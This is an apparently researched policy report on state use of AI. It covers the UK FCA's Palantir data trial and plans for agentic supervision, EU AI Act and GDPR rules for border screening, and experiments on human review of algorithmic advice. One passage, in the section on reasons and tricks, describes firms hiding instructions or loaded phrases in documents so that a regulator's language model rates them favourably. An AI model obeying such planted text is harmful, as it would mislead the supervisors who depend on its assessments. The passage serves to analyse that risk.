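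Secrecy is harder to deal with. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with its own technical experts, some working for each party and some for both. Staff with security clearances would examine classified systems on secure computers, so Congress could check the executive's claims without relying on the executive's experts. Voters still could not judge a secret system, and members who found a problem might be unable to explain their vote. The proposal also offers little protection if the president's party controls Congress and approves whatever he asks for.

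### What Congress is considering

Congress has not adopted anything like O'Keefe's plan. The bills on human judgement in weapons, including the Senate's draft defence bill, would set general rules without requiring a vote on each system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

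Another provision responds to the Anthropic dispute. As of 30 July, the annual defence legislation would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). If the provision amends only § 3252, the law at issue in the summary judgment hearing, it would not affect § 4713 or the surviving ban. It would protect a supplier that refuses a use of its model, but the Pentagon could still find another supplier that agrees.

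## Financial supervisors and the UK regulator's trial of Palantir

In early 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) let Palantir's software search its files on financial crime. Members of Parliament (MPs) worried about what Palantir might learn, and whether the state was coming to depend on a company that also works for US immigration enforcement and the US military. The Anthropic dispute, by contrast, was about how far a supplier may limit what the state does with its software.

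The FCA oversees about 42,000 firms, from high street banks to crypto exchanges, according to City AM's *FCA hands Palantir sensitive data in AI crime push*. It cannot watch them all closely, so it matters a lot how it chooses which ones to look at.

### Where AI enters a supervisor's work

A financial supervisor decides which firms may do business. A company that wants to sell investments applies for a licence, and the supervisor checks its finances, managers and plans. It then monitors the firm through regular reports and trading data, and inspects it if something looks wrong. It can fine the firm, restrict its business or take away its licence. If a bank is failing, the authorities may have to sell it or close it within days. In Britain the Bank of England handles failing banks, while the FCA deals mainly with how firms treat their customers and whether markets are honest.

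Financial supervisors have mostly used AI at the monitoring stage. A language model can summarise a long filing, and other software can rank firms by risk or search for anomalies. Suppose a trader who normally buys £10,000 of shares a day buys £2 million of one company's shares on the afternoon before a takeover bid. Software can flag the purchase because it is far larger than usual and came just before the price jumped. The software cannot determine whether the trader had inside information or had read a rumour in a newspaper, so an investigator has to find out.

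Money laundering is hard to spot because the evidence is usually scattered. A customer complaint, a bank's report and a list of company directors may appear to name three different people when all three are the same man using different spellings of his name. Working out which records refer to the same person is called *entity resolution*. It can reveal a fraud network that no single file shows, but a wrong match puts an innocent person into the network, and an investigator who sees only the finished diagram may not notice the error.

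Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, uses this kind of search. Its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool scans data on public contracts for patterns that may show companies secretly agreeing who will win, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). For example, three companies might take turns submitting the lowest bid. The authority says such technology complements its legal and economic analysis rather than replacing it.

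The FCA is using AI to review firms' documents, speed up routine casework and help investigators find financial crime across separate datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Becomes Part of the Machinery of UK Financial Supervision* (2026). The regulator's most ambitious project is a "first responder" for wholesale markets, where financial firms trade with each other. In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said the regulator was exploring AI agents for this job. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day, and Rathi wants agents to work through it alongside human supervisors and catch market abuse sooner.

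By October the plan had become more definite. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator". National Law Review reports that the first responder will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their wholesale transactions, so that staff can spend more time on complex work. The FCA also wants AI tools for the 60,000 legal and accounting firms whose money-laundering controls it will oversee from 2028. Adding these firms could more than double the number it supervises.

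It is unclear how much of the first responder's work a person will check. If it only raises alerts, it is a triage tool, and its most important decision is to leave a firm alone. It may still improve supervision by reading all the transactions of small trading firms, which probably get very little human attention today. The risk is that supervisors start to treat firms without alerts as if they had examined them.

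### What the adoption surveys measure

Two surveys from 2026 differ considerably on how common AI is among supervisors. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Of those 130, 48% were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were scaling up. Among financial firms, 40% reported advanced adoption, compared with 20% of regulators.

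Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) makes the technology sound far more established. Only nine of the 35 institutions that answered (25.7%) reported no AI use. The other 74.3% used it, which the article rounds up to "more than 75%". The previous year's figure was 24.2%.

Adoption may really have tripled in a year, since chatbots are cheap and easy to try. But 35 is a small sample, and the mix of institutions that answer could change from year to year. The two surveys also count different things. Central Banking counts any use for supervision, most commonly summarising, so an authority where one team summarises reports counts the same as one that uses software to rank every bank in the country. The Cambridge survey separates exploring, piloting and scaling, so an authority could easily count as a user in one survey and as only exploring in the other.

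The Cambridge figures for particular tasks are more informative. About 31% of the regulators were piloting or had deployed AI to detect market misconduct, 27% to supervise controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, and 25% for consumer protection. These tasks mainly involve finding and sorting. Neither survey's headline figures show how much of supervision AI carries out or how often software makes a decision. It is also uncertain whether the tools work, since 63% of the regulators said it was hard to measure the value of the AI they had deployed.

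### Twelve weeks with the FCA's files

The Palantir trial began on 30 January 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack. The contract was worth £375,000 for 12 weeks. In the tender notice, the FCA asked for "true enterprise search across all FCA datasets". An investigator may currently have to search one system for complaints, another for emails and a third for banks' reports. Enterprise search software lets them search all of these with one query.

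The files were very sensitive. City AM lists suspicious activity reports, consumer complaints, internal investigations, emails, call recordings and material from monitoring social media. A bank files a suspicious activity report when it thinks a customer may be laundering money, so these reports record suspicions rather than findings. Law Gazette adds that the data included fraud networks the FCA had already identified and more than 20,000 social media sources.

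Many of the people in these files are not suspects. *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay in The Guardian on FCA's AI contract* (2026), from the law firm Hickman & Rose, quotes one of the firm's partners on the FCA's power to compel companies to hand over information during an investigation. The partner, Houssemayne du Boulay, told City AM that this could include hundreds of complete email accounts. Each would contain an employee's messages to colleagues, customers and perhaps a doctor, even if the investigators needed only ten emails about one trade. He warned of serious privacy concerns if anyone used the data to train an AI system.

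The FCA chose to use real data for the trial instead of synthetic data, which consists of artificial records made to resemble real ones. City AM notes that experts often recommend synthetic data for testing. The FCA's choice is understandable, because synthetic data contains only the patterns somebody thought to include, and finding a planted fraud ring doesn't prove that software can find one nobody knows about. But the FCA could have tested this ability on a smaller set of closed cases whose outcomes it already knew, and provided the rest of the data only if the software did well.

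Michael Levi, who studies financial crime at Cardiff University, told City AM there had been "serious under-exploitation" of regulatory data. This is a good reason for the trial. If the FCA holds evidence about a fraudster in separate databases and never connects it, the next victims lose their savings because the regulator did not search its own data well enough. They are also unlikely to find out, since nobody tells victims that the FCA already had the evidence.

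### What the safeguards cover

Under the FCA's conditions, Palantir acts only as a *data processor*, which means it may use the data only as the FCA instructs. The data stays in the UK, the FCA keeps the encryption keys, and Palantir must delete the data when the trial ends. Any intellectual property from the analysis belongs to the FCA. The regulator also said the trial gave no access to live trading records and created no risk of long-term lock-in, according to FStech's *FCA defends Palantir deal as MPs raise data concerns*.

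These terms are sensible, but holding the encryption keys protects the data less than it seems to. Encryption keeps stored files from anyone without the key, but search software has to read a file to find anything in it. The FCA can use the keys to cut off access whenever it likes, but it needs other controls to restrict what people see while the system is running, such as limits on which Palantir engineers can log in and a record of what they open. Deleting the data also doesn't erase what the supplier has learned about how the regulator looks for fraud, a concern that one person familiar with the FCA's work raised with City AM.

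On 24 March MPs on the Treasury Committee questioned Rathi, Rusu and other FCA officials about the deal. CNA's *Britain's FCA defends Palantir contract award before lawmakers* reports the FCA's assurance that Palantir would not have access to regulatory intelligence. The Guardian had just reported that Palantir's software would have access to case intelligence files. Both statements could be true if the software reads the files but the company's staff do not, so the rules for its engineers are important.

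The MPs also asked about the CLOUD Act, an American law that can oblige US technology companies to give data to US authorities. Rusu said it would not apply to this arrangement. The Act covers data a company controls, wherever the company keeps it, so storing the data in Britain would not guarantee this. The FCA's case is presumably that Palantir does not control the data, but whether it does would depend on the same technical details.

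None of these critics reported that data had leaked or that Palantir had misused it. Palantir said its software could process data only on the customer's instructions and that the company could not commercialise it. The privacy harm is therefore a prediction, but the FCA did expose a very large store of personal information to a new system.

### What followed the trial

Ian Phoenix, the FCA's director of data, technology and information, said the trial was "not the introduction of an operational AI system". But a trial that uses real cases is hard to separate from operational use, because an investigator who finds an active fraud ring during a test will not ignore it.

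London's Metropolitan Police showed how quickly this can happen when it used Palantir's software to look for misconduct among its own staff. Within a week, the force had identified hundreds of possible breaches, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot*. Police arrested two officers and sent notices to 500 others flagged for abusing the shift-scheduling system. The pilot was planned for 8 to 12 weeks but lasted six months, and the force had not compared Palantir with other suppliers. The results may well have justified more work, but a pilot with real consequences is already operational for the people it flags. An organisation that gets results in the first week also has little reason to pause and seek competing bids.

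The FCA's 12-week trial would have ended in late April. During the trial, Law Gazette reported that Palantir hoped to win a permanent contract, which could eventually extend to law firms' money-laundering data. It is unclear whether the FCA awarded one or what the trial's results were. Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026) reports that the committee was still questioning the FCA's leaders about Palantir in October. At that hearing, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Rusu said financial crime costs the UK about £15 billion a year and gave this as a reason for the FCA to invest in its own AI capability. That investment could mean building tools, buying them or both.

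A useful evaluation would report how many leads the software produced, how many of them investigators already had, and how many were wrong. Without those numbers, nobody outside the FCA can tell whether the £375,000 it spent improved fraud detection or only helped staff find what they already knew more quickly.

### How a state comes to depend on one supplier

John Glen, a Conservative member of the Treasury Committee, worried that Palantir would become "ubiquitous across government". He asked whether anything could stop it becoming a monopoly. Rusu answered that the FCA had run the procurement "blind", so officials did not know the winning bidder's identity until the process was over. Rathi conceded there was a big strategic question about large technology companies in public functions, but said the FCA needed the best tools and Palantir had won.

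A blind competition protects against favouritism, which is a real danger in public contracts, but it doesn't address Glen's concern. Officials who don't know the bidder's name cannot consider how much of the government already runs on its software, unless the rules let them assess this another way. Even if each department makes a reasonable choice, the government as a whole can end up relying on one company. The FCA should know this problem, since it has warned financial firms that heavy reliance on a few large technology companies could create risks for the whole system.

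Colbert (2026), writing in *Revealed* in October, valued the British government's deals with Palantir at £992 million, of which the FCA trial is a tiny part. In June, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had called the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). It described Palantir as the most concerning example of dependence on a small group of suppliers that also includes Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The committee wanted the government to use a 2027 break clause to leave Palantir's largest civilian contract, a £330 million data platform for the National Health Service (NHS).

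The government agreed to write a strategy against lock-in but would not say whether it would use the clause, according to Wired-Gov's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government has since announced that the NHS contract will run until March 2029. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that a new competition will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The minister did not say whether Palantir could compete.

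The NHS timetable is good evidence that dependence is already a practical problem. The government had the right to leave in March 2027 and wants to rely less on any single supplier, but will stay for two more years. Part of the reason may be caution about hospitals, where a botched change of software could harm patients. The FCA could switch suppliers more safely after 12 weeks, but switching would be harder after five years, with every investigator trained on one system and thousands of links between datasets built inside it. The FCA would own its intellectual property, but might find much of it awkward to use elsewhere.

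McCluggage (2026), in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, agrees that MPs are right to warn about Palantir but thinks Microsoft's hold on government computer systems is the bigger problem. A supplier of email and office software gets much less attention than one that works for armies and immigration police, but losing it overnight could stop more of the government's work. Replacing Palantir with another company in the same position would address objections to its other customers and its founder's politics, but would leave the government just as dependent on a supplier.

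Officials can refuse a contract, at least early on. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million deal between the Metropolitan Police and Palantir in May, citing concerns about the procurement. Palantir took legal action and has since settled, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*.

### Should a supervisor's software act without approval?

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the regulator build an "agentic supervisory model". At present, a firm gathers evidence and submits a report, which a supervisor reads and asks questions about. Under the model, AI agents would sort the reports, test the evidence against the rules, draft information requests and track unresolved problems. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services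 (The Mills Review)* (2026) presents this as a recommendation for its board to consider, though Rusu's speech in October suggests the regulator likes the idea.

Mills describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. When AI is a consultant, it recommends and the person decides. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer watches while AI acts within agreed limits. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) notes that Mills would take the FCA's own AI up to the approver stage but not the observer stage. A human would therefore stay in the loop. Mills leaves decisions on intervention and enforcement to human supervisors, and doubts that full autonomy would suit Britain's regulatory framework or public opinion.

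One argument for going further starts from facts that Mills accepts. Firms and their customers are handing more work to agents. If many of these agents rely on similar models, a fault in one widely used model could spread through the market very quickly. A supervisor who needs an hour to read a file and approve a response may act only after the damage is done. The volume of data makes this worse. If one in a million of the FCA's billion daily rows looked suspicious, software would raise 1,000 alerts a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 500 hours, a full day's work for about 67 people. The FCA would have to hire many more staff, ignore most alerts, approve actions without reading them, or let the software act.

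Stock exchanges already do something like this when they automatically halt trading after a sharp price fall, without anyone approving each halt. The rule is public, and trading can resume after a short halt. A supervisor's agent could presumably have similar powers, such as delaying a suspicious payment for an hour or requiring a firm to explain a strange trade by the end of the day.

The evidence does not yet support the claim about pace. Legal 500 describes a survey of firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered it in full, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. A supervisor does not need software that acts in milliseconds to oversee a bank where a manager still approves the loan. This may change quickly, and high-speed trading already leaves no time for a person to approve each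 order. For now, speed is a reason to prepare automatic powers for a few fast markets, not for supervision in general.

### Reasons, tricks and shared mistakes

A supervisor must be able to explain the action it takes against a firm. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can restrict a firm's business immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary, but it must give written reasons, and the firm can challenge them before a tribunal. The FCA can therefore act first and argue its case later, but it is expected to have reasons when it acts. If an AI agent restricts a firm at 2 a.m. and an official writes the explanation at 9 a.m., the official is explaining a decision they didn't make and may be guessing at the reasons for it.

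Explaining decisions also helps firms avoid detection. Suppose an agent flags every transfer above £10,000 to a certain kind of account. The first firm it restricts will ask why, and if the FCA answers honestly, other firms will learn to send £9,900. If a person investigates first, the FCA can keep the alert secret and base its decision on the evidence the investigator finds. But when an agent acts directly on its alert, the FCA has nothing else to cite, so it would have to reveal the trigger or give a poor explanation.

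Criminals might also attack the model. RegTech Analyst's *Palantir wins FCA deal to mine UK financial crime data* quotes Houssemayne du Boulay's warning that a bad actor "could take steps to influence that system when it reviews material". A firm that knows a language model will read its documents first could fill them with phrases that make a favourable assessment more likely, or hide instructions in text a human reader would not see. This is a prediction, and he gave no example of a firm that had done it to the FCA. Firms have always tried to tell supervisors what they want to hear, but a trick that works on a model can work on every file it reads until someone notices. Human supervisors differ from each other, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next.

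Shared models could also cause honest mistakes. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. If a bank and its supervisor use the same model, money laundering that the bank's software misses may get past the supervisor's too. Several reviewers missed the error about the school in Minab in a similar way, because they relied on one database entry. Mills warns about common points of failure among firms, and a supervisor that buys the same model can fail in the same way. Using a different model would help, as would sending people to inspect a random sample of firms that no software has flagged.

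An agent that intervenes can also make mistakes on a large scale. If it checked the 9,000 small wholesale firms every trading day and wrongly restricted 0.1% of them each day, it would impose 9 wrongful restrictions a day, or 2,250 over 250 trading days. Lifting a restriction after a few hours would not always undo the harm, because a firm's customers may hear that the regulator has stopped it from trading and move their money elsewhere. For a bank, a false alarm could start the run that the supervisor was trying to prevent. No such case is known from the FCA's tools, which Mills would keep under human approval.

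A firm ruined this way would struggle to get compensation, because British law protects the FCA from paying damages for its mistakes unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. That protection is easier to accept when an official has weighed the evidence and can be questioned about it. The FCA expects senior managers at the firms it oversees to be personally accountable for the AI their business deploys. Rusu has also said firms will have to report significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA could apply both rules to itself by naming a senior official responsible for each agent and publishing failures, including wrong alerts that a supervisor caught in time.

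These objections are much weaker against small steps than against large ones. An automatic request for information takes up some of a firm's staff time, and the FCA can withdraw it. A brief delay to a payment under a published rule is more serious but still mostly reversible. Mills would have a supervisor approve even the information requests. That is probably too cautious, particularly if approving hundreds of them leaves supervisors less time to read the evidence before deciding to close a firm.

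## How European Union law treats AI in the three fields

The European Union's main law on AI would impose very few duties on a financial supervisor in Paris that built a tool like the FCA's "first responder". It would place a simple risk score used in an immigration office in the strictest category of permitted AI, and it would not apply to a targeting system like Maven.

The EU regulates AI through the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and most of its duties apply to uses it classifies as *high-risk*.

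### What the AI Act covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including migration, asylum and border control. The uses listed in that area are lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses by entering or staying, tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence, and tools that detect or identify people, except those that check travel documents.

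Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company does the work. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that international law is the better framework for military AI and that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Governments pushed for this exclusion. ECNL (2022), a civil liberties law group, describes a draft from the Council, where those governments negotiate, that excluded national security as well as military uses.

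The AI Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. If police and an intelligence agency share a system, it stays high-risk, though the agency has no duties under the Act, according to the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidelines were still a draft when consultation on them closed in July. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A government could try to avoid the Act by describing border surveillance as national security.

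Annex III has no entry for financial supervisors' own tools. Its credit scoring entry covers scores for people, not companies, and excludes fraud detection. The law enforcement entries cover criminal investigations, and the draft guidelines exclude administrative work such as a financial intelligence unit's analysis of money-laundering reports.

A tool that profiles a named trader for a criminal case would still be high-risk. The line between criminal and administrative work is unclear in financial supervision, because the Court of Justice indicated in *Garlsson Real Estate* (2018) that an administrative fine for market manipulation could be criminal in nature. But a supervisor using a tool that only ranks firms has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even if the supervisor's next step could put a firm out of business.

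### Why human review is not an exemption

Under the EU's draft guidelines, an AI system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and a provider (the company or agency that develops the system) cannot avoid the category just by adding a human reviewer. An EU immigration agency also cannot avoid it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, whereas the US Department of Homeland Security does so with its "principal basis" test. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists surveillance towers as high-risk if they detect people so that border guards can respond. The US department exempted its own towers because agents review every alert.

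The Act has an exemption, which the Commission calls a filter, for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has finished, and checks for patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people can never use it. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, though they must document their reasoning and register the system. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, criticises this kind of self-assessment in *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*. It objects that police will judge the legality of their own experiments on migrants.

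The filter could exempt software like Britain's asylum summarisation tool. The Commission's examples treat neutral summaries of interviews as preparatory unless the system introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements". Language models do this by accident, and it is unclear whether accidental additions would count, since classification depends on what the provider intended. Omissions are even harder to classify, because a summary that leaves out a sentence about an arrest introduces no new elements.

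The Commission is stricter about systems built from several parts. If AI calculates how often past travellers on each route overstayed, and ordinary software uses the results to flag named travellers, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk even though neither part is high-risk alone. A similar rule in the United States would have made it harder to exempt ELITE, in which AI extracts addresses and other software may draw the map.

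### What Article 14 requires of the human

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

This article, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, is mainly a design rule. A separate article requires the authority using the system to assign trained, competent staff with the power to intervene, but neither article sets a minimum time per file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. An inspector could confirm that every screen has an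 override button and every officer has a training certificate without learning whether anyone would catch a mistake.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as when a camera at a ferry terminal matches a man's face to a photograph in a database of deported people. At least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before the authority acts on it. The rule does not apply to a gate that compares a traveller's face with their own passport.

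The two-person check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The lawmakers' only explanation, in recital 73, is that these areas have "specificities". That is a weak reason, because the same recital keeps the burden small by allowing the system's operator to be one of the two checkers and the software to log the checks automatically. The exception needs a basis in law, so a border agency cannot decide by itself that one person is enough. But the exception covers the areas where a false match can most easily lead to detention.

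### The part of the register that the public cannot see

Public authorities must register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Article 49 puts the entries for migration and law enforcement in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can access. According to Statewatch's *Annex II*, these entries also leave out some information, including the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of its effects on fundamental rights.

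In 2022 the Council defended its changes to the law enforcement rules by citing the need to keep sensitive operational data confidential. This is a fair reason to hide the exact rule that triggers a check, because smugglers would adapt to it, but not to hide from the public that a system exists. The United States has weaker rules in many other respects but is more open about which systems exist, since the Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of most of its AI uses.

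An article on Verfassungsblog about asylum seekers criticises the secret section and the Act's unclear procedural protections. *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders*, published by Verfassungsblog in 2024, also predicts that the exceptions will create gaps in accountability. The Act will require authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, which may partly close these gaps. A refused applicant could then learn that AI was involved, but a journalist or charity looking for patterns across thousands of cases would have no public list to start from.

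### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Lawmakers said that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

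Systems already in use by then have more time to comply. They must comply if their design changes significantly, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An immigration office that starts using a risk score in November 2027 could run it for two years and nine months before the oversight duty applied. The Act's bans and data protection law already apply.

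### When a score is already a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Britain later loosened its version of this right. One exception in the article allows such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The article covers all automated processing of personal data, so an agency cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is not AI.

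For years, the obvious way around EU limits on fully automated decisions was to have a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. But the German court handling her case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

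The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA, the German credit agency, would say it had made no decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

The same test can apply to a risk flag in a visa office. Suppose (with invented numbers) that officials refuse 970 of every 1,000 flagged applicants. If they spend two minutes on each file and their reasons repeat the flag, the flag probably counts as the decision. If they spend 20 minutes and can cite a forged bank statement in nearly every case, the flag may be accurate and the officials may be deciding on independent evidence. The ruling sets no percentage, so the authority would have to show what else its officials relied on. Had EU law applied, the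 US detention tool would probably have met the test, because officers almost never rejected its recommendations to detain.

There are two objections to this conclusion. First, SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas an immigration office that both produces and uses a flag can be asked to explain it, so a court might see less need to treat the flag as a decision. Second, the flag must have a significant effect. Moving a file to a slower queue may not be enough, although a delay that makes someone miss a birth or a job could well be.

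If the flag counts as a decision, the authority needs a law that permits automated decisions and protects the people affected. SCHUFA therefore does not ban such flags, but authorities lose much of the benefit of having an official routinely sign off on them.

### Passenger data and self-learning systems

An earlier ruling limits the software itself. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

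The court held that the requirement for pre-determined criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It was also concerned that nobody might be able to tell why an opaque program had picked out a passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result in court. The court said human reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly identified.

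Under the court's wording, a police unit could probably still use machine learning to suggest criteria, have people review them, and then fix them in place, much as Canada does with its visa models. A very complicated fixed model would be harder to defend because it could be as opaque as one that keeps learning.

The court also required the unit to have clear, objective rules for human review of matches, and to give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the automated result. Passengers need not see the criteria at first, but they must be able to understand how the criteria work. In a legal challenge, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. The ruling interprets only the passenger data directive, but courts may well reason similarly about other systems that screen travellers.

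### ETIAS, step by step

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel to 30 European countries, but it is not yet in operation. Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date* reports that the EU had planned to launch it in late 2026 but removed that date. Rowland (2026) wrote in *ETIAS* on 17 October that there was still no new date. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, links the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new database of border crossings.

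An ETIAS applicant will pay €20 and fill in an online form. The form asks for personal and passport details, education, occupation, travel plans, criminal convictions and past trips to conflict zones, according to austria.info's *ETIAS*. The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS sets out what happens after the form is submitted.

Software compares the answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases and with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime. It also applies *screening rules*, which look for combinations of characteristics that the EU associates with security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks. The characteristics can include age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The rules must not be based solely on sex or age, or use information that reveals race, religion or political opinions, but nationality and city together can come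 close to revealing ethnicity.

If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation without human review, usually within minutes. Canada also allows software to approve applicants on its own. If there is a match, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, first checks whether the data correspond to the applicant. This check is useful when someone shares a name with a wanted person, but much less so when the match is with a screening rule. If the rule picks out 27-year-old nurses from a certain city, Frontex can confirm that the applicant is one, but this does not show whether she is likely to overstay.

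Confirmed and doubtful matches go to a national unit in one of the participating countries, and only that unit may refuse the application. It must refuse if the applicant is already subject to an EU alert refusing entry. If the match is with a screening rule, the regulation requires the unit to assess the applicant individually and forbids it to decide automatically on the basis of the match. The unit normally has four days to decide, with up to 14 more if it asks for further information or up to 30 more if it invites the applicant to an interview.

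The ETIAS rule is stronger than most in other countries because it bans refusing an applicant on a match alone, even if an official signs the decision. The SCHUFA judgment could help to enforce it. If national units refused nearly everyone whom the screening rules matched, an applicant could argue that the match was the real decision. As in SCHUFA, two separate organisations are involved, since Frontex's unit sets the detailed risk indicators and a national official signs the refusal. The ETIAS regulation could hardly count as a law authorising automated refusals, because it forbids them.

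A refused applicant must be told the grounds and can appeal in the country that refused, under that country's law. The appeal will help the applicant little if the notice mentions only an "illegal immigration risk" and the judge cannot see the indicator behind it. The passenger data ruling is a good argument for letting the judge see the indicator.

The AI Act may add less. Draft guidelines on the Act treat personal risk flags in travel authorisation as high-risk but exempt checks that a form is complete. The screening might not count as AI if Frontex staff wrote the indicators themselves from ordinary statistics. If ETIAS enters service before 2 August 2027, any AI components it contains need not comply with the Act until the end of 2030.

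## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Almost every safeguard in the three fields relies on an official to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, but mostly with tasks from outside government, such as choosing job applicants. No published experiment seems to have asked immigration officers, targeting staff or financial supervisors to check a current language model's output for planted errors. The UK Home Office's asylum pilots came fairly close, but specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty.

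### Following advice that fits a prejudice

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's, so the experiments found no sign that people defer to machines in particular.

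In the second experiment the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to choose which families to investigate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials unusually alert to this kind of bias. If so, the result may not hold in a country that has had no such scandal, or in the Netherlands ten years later.

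A reviewer who trusts a tool selectively can make its results less fair than one who always defers to it. If a fair tool wrongly flags ten people from each of two ethnic groups, a reviewer who accepts every flag leaves ten people in each group under suspicion. A reviewer who clears six from the first group and two from the second leaves four under suspicion in one and eight in the other. Fewer people suffer overall, but the result is now unfair, and an audit of the software alone would not find the cause.

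### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), and give details of the design in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

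The researchers first recruited 528 "applicants". Each did sums for five minutes, which simulated work. Each also received some money and then decided how much to pay back, which simulated a loan. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they chose well.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told each advised group what its AI did, and warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

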